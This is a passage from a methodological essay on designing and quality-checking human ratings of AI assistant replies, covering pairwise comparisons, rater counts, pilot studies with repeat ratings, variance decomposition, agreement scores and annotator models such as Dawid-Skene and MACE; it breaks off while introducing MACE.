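The television-violence study is the standard warning against defining categories too tightly. Its raters agreed closely, but on categories that few viewers would recognise. Kraus and Kroll blame the pursuit of agreement. For subjective tasks, they advise relying on concepts that most people understand but cannot define precisely, since rigid rules keep raters from using what they know. Harvey and colleagues likewise warn that in any kind of measurement, raters can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. High agreement does not reveal this error, but people outside the project can detect it by reading some replies that scored 5 and some that scored 2, without seeing the guidelines.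 If they cannot see why the scores differ, the standard no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by helpful.

A project that uses detailed guidelines can ask raters to record which one they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two raters gave different scores under different guidelines, the guidelines probably conflict; if they applied the same guideline, its wording is more likely to be the problem. Recording the guideline takes extra time on every item, so it is most useful while the guidelines are still changing.

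### Splitting the question

When a question mixes facts with opinion, a project can ask about the two separately, using a written standard for the facts and a personal view for the rest. For the reply about Canberra, the form might look like this:

| Question | Answers offered | If raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply name the right capital? | Yes, no, cannot say | Someone is wrong |
| Are the museum and the lake both in Canberra? | Yes, no, cannot say | Someone is wrong, or did not look it up |
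| If the facts are right, how useful would this plan be to you? | 1 to 5, cannot say | They may want different things from a trip |

The words "if the facts are right" are meant to stop raters from marking the reply down twice for one mistake. Some will do it anyway, but separate questions about accuracy and usefulness help the project detect this. If a rater gives low usefulness scores only to replies they also marked as wrong, the scores may reflect errors more than taste.

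After splitting the question, the company needs a rule for combining the answers, for instance that no reply with the wrong capital can score above 2. The company writes this rule down once and can change it later without collecting new ratings. If raters answered a single helpfulness question instead, each would privately make up their own rule.

Splitting a question works less well when its parts depend on each other. Whether a joke is funny has no factual part worth asking about separately, and a long list of questions about a two-line reply will mostly tire the raters.

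### Defining a range of acceptable answers

When several scores are reasonable, a project can specify which ones. In *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*, Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng (2018) define acceptable variation as the range of answers to an item that meet the task's standard of quality. They reject both the idea that every item has one true answer and the opposite idea that whatever the crowd says is true.

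Examples from Palomaki and colleagues show why the number of people who choose an answer cannot determine whether it falls within the acceptable range. In one dataset, 15 people read a sentence about riboflavin and riboflavin deficiency and chose terms for how the two are related. Only one person chose "prevents", which is acceptable if the sentence refers to a recommended intake of the vitamin. Three people chose "symptom", which the researchers think may fall outside the range. In another dataset, ten people described a recording of an electric food mixer. Six called it a drill, which is wrong, and two called it a machine, which is vague but acceptable.

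To find the range, the researchers suggest starting with an open-ended trial, sorting the unexpected answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and then adding the acceptable ones to the options. On a fixed scale from 1 to 5 there are no new options to add, but the project can do the equivalent by writing down which scores each kind of reply rules out:

- The reply names the wrong capital: 1 or 2.
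- The capital is right but the plan is thin: 2 to 4.
- The capital is right and the plan is detailed: 3 to 5.

A rating of 4 for the thin plan then needs no explanation, but a rating of 1 does. The ranges overlap on purpose, because separate ranges would amount to a prescriptive scale with three levels.

Someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable, and in the riboflavin case the researchers did. They acknowledge that people who design a task can miss what an outsider would notice. If three colleagues who all like detailed itineraries set the range, it may exclude a sincere rating of 2. It is therefore safer to review ratings outside the range than to reject them automatically. Palomaki and colleagues also suggest mixing in unrelated questions with clear answers, so that there is more reason to trust an unusual opinion from a rater who gets those right.

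### Scores, comparisons and the option not to choose

Comparisons remove the effect of differences in raters' severity. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulation to test how much this helps. The simulation had 512 items, whose true strengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 raters, who perceived those strengths with some error. The aim was to separate the items above average from those below.

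In one method, three raters gave each item a yes or no according to their own thresholds, and the majority decided. In the other, raters compared random pairs, and the Elo system, best known from chess, turned the results into ratings. Elo predicts that item A will beat item B with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R is an item's current rating. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with different units. After each comparison, A's rating changes by k × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k set to 32, a win between two equally rated items moves each by 16 points. If A leads by 400 points, a win earns it only 3 more, while a tie costs it 13.

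Comparisons were more accurate when raters' thresholds varied widely. When raters perceived the items differently, or some answered at random, comparisons and votes were about equally accurate for the same number of tasks, and comparisons did better only when the project paid for more of them than the three votes per item. Part of the advantage therefore comes from limiting the votes to three, and the gap narrowed when Narimanzadeh and colleagues allowed up to 13.

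The study does not settle whether the helpfulness project should use comparisons, because it tested them against yes-or-no votes, which record less information than scores from 1 to 5. Its analysis also depends on the assumption that opinions about each item cluster around a single meaningful average, so its results don't apply to a reply that half the raters love and half hate.

The usual objection to comparisons used to be their cost, because 10,000 replies make about 50 million pairs. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that a project can compare a random selection of pairs, and that the number needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. For 10,000 replies, that is about 92,000 times a constant that depends on the task. Their simulations, with up to 32,768 items, support this growth rate better than their trial with real people does. In the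 trial, raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace judged which of two Twitter conversations showed more disagreement, with two raters for each of the 820 possible pairs of 41 conversations. The researchers tested the formula on sets of 25 to 40 conversations. Over that range log N barely changes, so growth in proportion to N would fit the data almost as well.

Comparisons rank replies without showing whether any of them is good enough, and collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this. A company that wants to know whether its assistant improved between March and June, or whether a reply is fit to send, needs scores or a fixed reply to compare against.

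With any format, a project should decide what raters can do when they have no preference. Without a tie option, pairs that raters find equal will look like disputes. In the simulation, raters could call two items equal if the difference they perceived was below a cut-off. Accuracy improved as the cut-off rose to 0.8, then fell at higher cut-offs. With the simulation's default settings, raters would call about 39% of random pairs equal at a cut-off of 0.8 and about 79% at a cut-off of 2. A tie option therefore helps when it stops raters from inventing a preference, but lowers accuracy if they use it for differences they could have seen.

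Rating forms should have a "cannot say" option separate from the midpoint of the scale. A rater who calls two replies equal has compared them, which a rater who cannot open the attachment is unable to do. Without a way to report this, the rater is likely to choose 3, and an unanswerable item is recorded as a middling one. In Kraus and Kroll's survey, for example, 80 people judged whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. They chose "yes", "maybe" or "no", which the researchers coded as 1, 2 and 3 and averaged. An average of 2 could mean that everyone found the question borderline, that half said yes and half said no, or that people did not understand it. Agreement was low, at 0.21, so it matters which of these explanations is right.

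Lazy raters can use either option to avoid making a judgement, which is a reason to track how often each person uses them and perhaps to require a brief explanation for "cannot say".

### How many raters an item needs

Suppose 70% of all possible raters would call a plan useful and 30% would not. Three raters drawn at random all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. The majority label is the opposite of what most people think when at least two of the three hold the minority view, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups and shows how many replies a project could cover with 9,000 ratings.

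| Raters per reply | All agree | Minority view wins the vote | Typical error in the estimated 70% | Replies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 21.6% | 26 points | 3,000 |
| 5 | 17% | 16.3% | 20 points | 1,800 |
| 15 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 12 points | 600 |

Going from three raters to five means labelling 1,200 fewer replies, and the vote still gets the majority view wrong about one time in six. Fifteen raters do much better, but the project can then label only a fifth as many replies as with three. The number of raters needed also depends on how divided people are. Three raters return the minority view less than 3% of the time when opinion splits 90 to 10, but even fifteen return it 21% of the time when the split is 60 to 40.

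Starting with three raters and adding more only when they disagree, much as HelpSteer2 did for large gaps, saves money on clear cases but misses some real disagreement. When a reply splits people 70 to 30, three raters will all agree 37% of the time, and the project will record the reply as unanimous.

Averaging scores works better with few raters than voting does. If scores for a reply have a variance of 1, the average of three ratings is typically off by 0.58 points, the average of five by 0.45 and the average of 15 by 0.26. These errors double for a reply that half the raters score 1 and half score 5.

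Whether to spend the budget on more replies or more raters per reply depends on what the ratings are for. Three to five raters per item is common. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how many ratings it takes to tell two AI models apart reliably. For every dataset they tested, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure of performance, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than spreading the same total over more items.

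In a follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of measure affects the number of ratings and raters per item needed. They resampled real ratings to simulate one model that matched human raters and another with 30% of its answers scrambled, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference. For a set of social media comments, checking each model against the most common human label took 2,500 ratings, with one rater per comment. Checking it against the full spread of human labels took only 1,000 ratings, with 20 raters per comment. For the DICES conversations, the second kind of check also took 1,000 ratings, but with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. Ten conversations may be enough to detect scrambled answers, but they are far too few to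 find out where a real assistant goes wrong.

The same experiments show a weakness in the table above, which treats every rating as a fresh draw from the population. One person usually rates many items and brings the same tastes to all of them. When the researchers accounted for this in the social media comments, the number of ratings needed to check models against the most common label rose from 500 to 2,500. Fifteen people who each score all 600 replies would give much less information about users in general than a few hundred people who each score a few dozen.

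The number of labels per item needed to train a model can depend on what the model is meant to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, using only some of the labels each time. About ten labels per item gave most of the possible improvement in predicting how people's answers would divide, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50.

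Kraus and Kroll advise larger samples for projects where more disagreement is likely, and illustrate this with random subsets of the 800 answers in their survey. As the subsets grow, their results approach those of the full survey, and Kraus and Kroll take this as a sign that the survey represents their users. But this would happen with any survey, even one with too few respondents or the wrong ones.

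Once the helpfulness project has split its question, it can use a different number of raters for each part. Three raters are usually enough to check whether a reply names the right capital, since careful people will rarely disagree. The usefulness question needs more raters, though not on every reply. With 9,000 ratings for that question, the project could have 15 people score each of 400 replies and three people score each of another 1,000. If it also wants to ask some raters the same question twice, it could reserve a few hundred of the 9,000 ratings for that and score slightly fewer replies. The 400 replies should be a random sample. If the project picks them because the first three raters disagreed, it will overestimate how divided its users are.

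## Running a pilot to find out where disagreement comes from

The helpfulness project can run a pilot to learn why its raters disagree before it spends most of its budget. Thirty raters each score the same 40 replies for usefulness, for a total of 1,200 ratings. About two weeks later, each rater scores ten of the 40 again without seeing the earlier scores, for another 300. Each rater gets a different random ten, so the repeats cover all the replies. If the question does not change after the pilot, the first 1,200 scores can go into the main dataset.

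Few projects ask raters to label the same item more than once. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. When Harvey and colleagues raised the idea with one researcher who manages labelling projects, the researcher doubted that anyone had ever done it.

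The gap between the two sessions matters because raters may remember their first answers. Most of the 56 papers that gave a gap appear to have repeated items within a single session. Two of them compared different gaps, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the gap grew. A short gap therefore makes raters look more stable than they are, while a very long one gives them time to change their minds. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks in their own experiment, which produced the 25% inconsistency rate mentioned earlier.

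### Four parts of the variance

A simple model treats each score in the pilot as a sum:

score = overall average + item − severity + view + change

- *Item* is how far the reply's average score, across all possible raters, lies from the overall average.
- *Severity* is how much lower than other raters this rater scores in general.
- *View* is the rater's stable opinion of this particular reply, beyond what the reply's average and the rater's severity would predict. Someone who hates museums might always mark down the Canberra plan.
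- *Change* is whatever differs when the same rater scores the same reply again, whether because of tiredness, a slip or a judgement made up on the spot.

If the four parts vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. Suppose the total is 1.50, made up as follows.

| Part | Variance | Same for two raters scoring one reply? | Same for one rater scoring a reply twice? |
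|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Severity | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| View | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| Change | 0.30 | No | No |

The covariance of two scores is the total variance of the parts they have in common. Dividing it by the variance of a single score gives their correlation:

between two raters: 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.40

between one rater's repeats: (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 1.50 = 0.80

These figures pool the scores of all raters. An ordinary correlation between two particular raters is higher, at 0.60 / 1.30 = 0.46, because a constant difference in severity between them does not affect it.

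The project can estimate these parts from real scores, starting with the repeats. Half the average squared difference between a rater's two scores for the same reply estimates change, here 0.30. The same calculation for two different raters scoring the same reply gives 0.90, which combines severity, view and change. The remaining 0.60 of the total belongs to the items. Comparing the raters' averages over the 40 replies, with a small correction for noise, gives 0.20 for severity. Subtracting change and severity from 0.90 leaves 0.40 for view. Standard statistical software can estimate all four parts at once with a mixed-effects model.

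Without repeats, the project could still estimate the variance for items and for severity, but it would have only a combined figure of 0.70 for view and change. That figure could come from raters with firm and varied opinions or from raters who cannot reproduce their own answers. If view made up 0.65 of it and change 0.05, repeats would correlate at 0.97. If the two figures were swapped, repeats would correlate at only 0.57. The correlation between raters would be 0.40 in both cases. A company that kept every dissenting score would be recording real opinions in the first case and mostly noise in the second.

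Adding more raters or more replies does not solve this. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores, one for each combination of 300 writers, two tasks and 24 versions of the scoring software. The variance specific to a single combination still cannot be separated from pure error, because each combination has only one score.

Repeats are useful for diagnosis but a poor way to improve a reply's average score. Averaging two scores from one rater leaves an error variance of 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with 0.45 when the two scores come from different raters. After the pilot, extra money is usually better spent on new raters than on repeats.

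The correlations also depend on which replies are in the pilot. If the project used 40 replies of nearly equal quality, the item variance might fall from 0.60 to 0.10. The correlation between raters would then drop from 0.40 to 0.10, although the raters had not changed. The pilot should therefore use a random sample of the replies the project plans to rate, and the project should check the variances as well as the correlations.

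### One shared truth or several

The pilot can measure how stable a rater's view is, but whether a stable, unusual view is an error depends on what counts as the truth. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out two versions of a statistical framework for this. In the shared-truth version, each item has one correct label, and raters miss it because of the item's difficulty, lasting tendencies such as bias or lack of expertise, or passing conditions such as fatigue.

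The individual-truth version lets the correct label differ between raters:

truth for this rater and item = shared truth + this rater's interpretation

The interpretation term corresponds to "view" in the helpfulness pilot. In an example from the paper, one rater always labels the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. One of them is wrong every time if we assume a shared truth, but both are right if we assume individual truths, because a rater then makes an error only by departing from their own standard.

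In the helpfulness pilot, item variance reflects differences in quality, which the project wants to measure. Chew and colleagues apply their models to errors, so in their framework a large item variance means that some items are much harder than others.

One proposed method for finding out whether a shared truth or individual truths fit a task better is to have raters judge one another's labels. A model then estimates how much the chance that a label is accepted depends on the item, the rater who gave the label, the rater judging it and the pairing of those two raters. If the item matters far more than anything else, the task behaves as if it has a shared truth. If the raters and pairings matter more, individual truths fit better.

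### Asking raters to review their own answers

The framework needs data in which raters return to earlier work, and such data are rare. Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues built to separate errors from valid variation (*VariErr NLI*, 2024). The task, language inference, is to decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four raters (master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explained labels.

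In a second round, the same four people saw all the explained labels, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. Chew and colleagues report a gap of two months between rounds, while Weber-Genzel and colleagues report at least one month for every rater. A label counted as an error if every rater who had given it to that item later did not endorse their own explanation.

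One item shows why the researchers relied on raters' verdicts on their own explanations. In the passage, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the raters had to decide whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. In the second round, all four raters rejected the explanation for entailment, including the one who wrote it. The rater who had chosen contradiction also rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it, so a majority vote among those three would have kept the contradiction label.

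| Explained labels kept | Number | Agreement score | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their author still endorsed | 1,712 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three raters accepted | 1,601 | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Raters therefore stood by 89% of their explained labels. After the self-review, items still averaged 1.5 different labels, so by the raters' own standards, much of the variation was not error. Agreement rose further when the other raters decided which labels to keep, but this is expected when a majority can remove unpopular labels.

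Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested simpler ways to find the errors. The 500 items had 878 different item-and-label combinations, of which 129 were errors. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowd workers for each item, so the researchers ranked the combinations by how few of those workers had chosen them. Of the 100 rarest, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection of the same size. At least 54 of the 65 false alarms were valid labels on items that had several, which is the kind of answer a project would want to keep. Ranking by the other three raters' verdicts found 47 errors in the top 100, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, found 46.

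Self-review is an imperfect test of error. Raters saw everyone's explanations together, so some may have dropped a reasonable answer because they read a better argument for another. Self-review also doesn't measure whether raters would give the same label twice, since a rater can accept an old explanation and still choose a different label when rating the item again.

### What the framework found in VariErr

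Chew and colleagues fitted both versions of their model to these data and then ran the pairwise test. The variances below are on the log-odds scale, so they can't be compared with the 1.50 in the helpfulness example.

| Model | Outcome | Variance between items | Variance between people | Other variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared truth | The label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05, between two ways of counting errors |
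| Individual truth | The rater later rejects their own explanation | 0.00 | 1.41 | None estimated |
| Pairwise test | A judge accepts an explanation | 0.94 | 1.16 for judges, 0.02 for authors | 0.23, between pairings |

Errors cluster on certain items under the shared-truth model, but under the individual-truth model they vary widely between raters and hardly at all between items. In the individual-truth model, a typical rater rejects an estimated 7% of their own explanations, while raters one standard deviation below and above reject about 2% and 21%.

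Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the evidence is weak. A rater might reject many of their own explanations because they worked carelessly in the first round or judged more strictly in the second. Carelessness and strictness are general tendencies, closer to rater severity than to a stable view of a particular item.

The pairwise test has a similar problem. By the paper's criteria, a clear case of individual truths would have much more variance between authors and between pairings than between items, but the results show the reverse. The largest figure, 1.16, measures how much the judges differed in strictness, and they could differ in this way while agreeing on what is true. The 0.23 for pairings is better evidence, since it means some raters were especially likely to accept each other's reasoning. But in four of the 16 pairings, raters judged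 their own work, so part of the figure could reflect leniency towards themselves. The paper also acknowledges that two raters may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

Ambiguous items also seem to confuse raters as a group while leaving each of them confident, but this pattern follows partly from how the researchers defined ambiguity. The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous items, while the odds of rejecting one's own explanation were about a third lower. The researchers called an item ambiguous if raters had accepted more than one label for it. Such items are bound to attract labels that differ from the consensus, and an item is less likely to qualify as ambiguous when raters reject their own labels.

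The shared-truth model includes a variance of 0.05 that Chew and colleagues treat as change within a rater. It comes from counting errors in two ways, once using the label alone and once also considering the explanation. Because nobody labelled an item twice, VariErr, unlike the helpfulness pilot, cannot separate a rater's view from change within the rater.

### Four raters and one kind of task

Four people are too few to show how much raters in general differ. Even if each person's tendency were known exactly and those tendencies followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between raters would run from about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. With the 30 raters in the helpfulness pilot, it would be about 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate.

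The items were also atypical. They came from a pool of items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so VariErr cannot show how common disagreement is in language inference. Chew and colleagues present their analysis as a proof of concept and call for tests on other tasks, with more raters and real repeats.

Abercrombie and colleagues ran a small experiment that actually repeated the labelling, across four tasks. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items per task, all chosen for high disagreement, and labelled them again two weeks later.

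| Task | Two raters agree | A rater repeats the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does the word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

If raters hold lasting differences of view, they should agree with their own earlier answers much more often than with each other. The gap between the two rates is widest for language inference, at 14 points, which gives some support to Chew and colleagues' conclusion about that task. It is only 6 points for offensive language, which most people would consider more subjective. This suggests that much of the disagreement about offensiveness in this sample came from people who were unsure of their own answers. Even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least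 consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few bad raters don't explain the instability.

### What to change after the pilot

The size of each part suggests where to look first.

| If this part is large | Possible reasons | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Raters see clear differences in quality | Keep the question and use fewer raters per reply |
| Severity | Raters require different amounts of quality for the same score | Go through scored examples together, or switch to comparisons |
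| View | Tastes differ, or raters understand the question differently | Collect reasons before rewording anything |
| Change | Preferences are weak, replies are hard to judge or raters are tired | Add a tie or "cannot say" option, simplify the question, shorten sessions |

In the worked example, view (0.40) is the largest part after item and the hardest to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test. The 0.40 could therefore come from differences in taste, which the project should keep, or from an unclear question, which it should fix.

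Outsiders are poor at telling these causes of disagreement apart. Abercrombie and colleagues had two researchers mark disputed items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and their final labels did not explain how often raters agreed with each other or with themselves. A better guide is the raters' own reasons, recorded with each score as in VariErr. If some raters write that they dislike museums, the disagreement is about taste and the project needs more raters per reply. If some judged how useful the plan was to themselves and others how useful it was to the person who asked, the wording needs to change.

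Reasons can also reveal faults in the answer options. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) examined 300 labels in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, from a task in which raters chose a connecting word to show how two sentences relate. They attributed 31% of the labels to real ambiguity, 15% to the mental effort the task demanded, 11% to error and 8% to the task's design. The other 35% matched another rater's label. In the design cases, a rater might avoid a reasonable answer because its connecting word sounded wrong in the sentence. Elsewhere in the data, two raters often chose "no relation" when an item was difficult. Anyone who saw only the labels could mistake this for a settled opinion.

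When raters' scores change a lot on rating the same replies again, the project should look at which replies caused the change. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A helpfulness project can leave out greetings and lose very little. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that such an answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind. Dropping such replies would remove the difficult cases that a company most needs to understand, so the company would do better to ask raters about balance and directness separately.

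*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where raters had called one much better than the other, because raters so often reversed their slight preferences. Dropping these unstable items made the test data cleaner, but the results do not show how the models handle close calls.

Some of the change between sessions comes from learning. One person interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that raters' understanding of a concept shifts as they work through the data. If most raters in the pilot score lower in the second session than in the first, they have probably become stricter with practice, and a training round before the main job would help. If scores move in both directions, tiredness or weak preferences are more likely causes. Chew and colleagues suggest addressing these with shorter sessions, breaks and random item order.

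A major rewording can alter all four variances, so it calls for a second, smaller pilot, again with repeats. If the combined figure for view and change fell from 0.70 to 0.50 after the rewording, without repeats there would be no way to tell whether raters agreed more with each other or changed their own opinions less.

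## Agreement scores and test questions, and how they penalise honest minorities

After the pilot, the helpfulness project hires hundreds of raters for the main job and has to check their work as it arrives. The standard checks compare a rater's answers with those of the project owner, those of other raters, or a "true" answer that a statistical model infers from all the ratings. On questions of opinion, these checks can rank an honest person with unusual tastes below someone who never reads the replies.

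### Test questions

A test question, often called a gold question, is an item with a known answer that the project mixes into the real work. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*, a guide from a large labelling company, recommends testing raters before they start and again throughout the job. The project sets a minimum accuracy, and the platform automatically removes anyone who falls below it.

The project supplies the answers to the test questions, and each rater gets an accuracy score. This assumes the project's answer is the only right one. In Appen's *Quality Management*, the standard for a rater's answer is the job owner's answer.

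The job owner's answer to a test question can be too narrow. LabelMe, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, includes one with the official label "street". Every rater who labelled it chose "inside city", which Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues consider equally acceptable in *Learning from Disagreement* (2021). If this photograph had been a test question, all of those raters would have failed it. Appen advises job owners to review questions that many raters miss or contest, since these may be too ambiguous to be fair. That helps when nearly everyone misses a question, but when 30% of raters miss it, the owner may assume it is just hard.

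Suppose 12 of a project's 20 test questions are factual and eight are matters of taste, where the manager's own view counts as the correct answer. A rater who gets every fact right but disagrees with the manager on all eight matters of taste scores 60%, so a 70% cut-off removes them. A careless rater who gets three facts wrong but shares the manager's tastes scores 85% and stays.

Short tests also remove good raters by chance. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of scoring below 70% on 10 questions, and about a 3% chance on 50.

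### Majority vote

Without an answer key, a project can collect several raters' answers to each item and treat the most common one as correct. This gives the project one label per item and a record of how often each rater matched that label. The method assumes that every item has one right answer. It also assumes that all raters are equally good at finding it, as *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) points out.

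Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer the longer of two replies and 30% prefer the shorter. With three raters per pair, someone who prefers the shorter reply will be in the majority 51% of the time, because only one of the other two has to agree with them. With 15 raters per pair, this falls to 9%, so paying for more ratings per pair lowers that rater's agreement score.

Training a model on majority labels can also penalise honest minorities. Balayn and Bozzon's *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) studied a dataset in which about 3,500 people rated the toxicity of Wikipedia comments. It grouped the raters by how often they disagreed with the majority. A model trained on the majority labels was least accurate at predicting the opinions of those who disagreed most.

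### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Raters can agree often simply because one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the two best-known agreement scores, correct for this:

score = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of items on which two raters agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything below chance. The two scores differ in how they calculate C:

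- *Kappa:* for each possible answer, multiply the share of rater 1's answers that it makes up by the share of rater 2's, then add up the results.
- *Alpha:* pool all raters' answers, square each answer's share of the pool, then add up the squares.

Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa both need at least two raters' answers to the same items. Alpha gives one number for a whole project, and it can handle missing answers and count near misses on a scale as partial agreement. Kappa gives a number for each pair of raters, so a project can score one rater by averaging their kappa with each of the others. Neither formula includes a true answer, but anyone who uses the scores to measure quality assumes that good raters agree.

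In the table, two raters mark 100 replies as helpful or unhelpful and agree on 80 of them. The alpha figures leave out a small-sample correction.

| Rater 1 marks as helpful | Rater 2 marks as helpful | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 80 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 90 | 90 | 80% | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Accurate raters can get a low agreement score when one answer is very common, because they would often agree by chance. If two raters each mark 90 out of 100 replies as helpful, chance alone would give 82% agreement, so 80% counts as worse than chance. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) describe a two-option task in which one answer is right 95% of the time and two raters are each right 90% of the time. They calculate a kappa of −0.053 by assuming that the raters agree 90% of the time. If the raters'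 errors are independent, however, the raters agree 82% of the time and kappa is 0.25, which is still very low for people who are usually right.

Bad raters can also get a high agreement score, because two people who make the same mistake agree. For example, two raters who are always wrong on a two-option task agree perfectly.

Agreement scores are also a poor guide to how many raters to remove. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that dropping the rater who agrees least with the others always raises the overall score, however good that rater's work is. A project that kept removing raters to raise the score would end up with only one.

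### When honest opinion splits 70 to 30

Suppose raters compare pairs of replies, and 70% of the honest raters always prefer the longer reply while the other 30% always prefer the shorter. The longer reply appears on the left half the time, so agreement by chance is 50%.

| Rater | Matches a random honest rater | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, always prefers the longer reply | 70% | 0.40 |
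| Picks the longer reply without reading either | 70% | 0.40 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.00 |
| Honest, always prefers the shorter reply | 30% | −0.40 |

Ranking raters by agreement puts honest dissenters last. Kappa gives the same order as raw agreement because it subtracts the same amount of chance agreement from everyone. If a project has 63 honest raters who prefer longer replies, 27 who prefer shorter ones and ten who flip coins, and it removes the lowest-ranked raters first, it will remove all 27 dissenters before any of the coin-flippers, and more data would only make this ranking more certain.

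The person who picks the longer reply without reading is indistinguishable from an honest member of the majority. They do even better if disagreement is spread across all the honest raters, with each preferring the longer reply in a random 70% of pairs. Two honest raters then agree 58% of the time, while the person who doesn't read matches an honest rater 70% of the time and so would have the highest agreement score in the project.

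### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key. They applied it to patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

From all the raters' answers, the model estimates the probability that each possible answer to an item is true, and how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is true. The calculation can start with the majority answers, estimate the raters' error rates from them, revise the answers using those rates, and repeat until the estimates stabilise. The model assumes that each item has exactly one true answer.

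Passonneau and Carpenter work through a two-option example that can apply to checking whether a reply contains a factual error. Suppose 20% of replies contain an error, and three raters check the same reply.

| Rater | Flags replies with an error | Flags replies without an error | This reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Flags it |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Flags it |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Does not flag it |

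The model multiplies the share of replies of each kind by the probability of these three responses:

error: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

no error: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Two of the three raters flagged an error, but the probability of one is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, because raters 1 and 2 often flag good replies and rater 3 rarely misses an error.

The model handles several kinds of bad rater well. A rater who flags 90% of replies regardless of content has no effect on the result, because their answer is equally likely whether or not the reply contains an error. A rater who is always wrong on a yes-or-no question is as useful as one who is always right, because the model reverses their answers.

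That reversal is a serious problem for honest minorities. When every pair splits 70 to 30 and the same people always dissent, the model labels the longer reply as correct. It then treats the dissenters as always wrong and counts each of their votes for the shorter reply as evidence for the longer one.

### MACE

MACE (short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler model that Hovy and colleagues designed to find spammers. It takes the same input as the Dawid-Skene model and also estimates the true answer to each item. For each rater, it estimates a trust score θ between 0 and 1 and a set of habits ξ, which are the probabilities of giving each answer when the rater isn't trying:

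P(rater gives answer a) = θ × (1 if a is true, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

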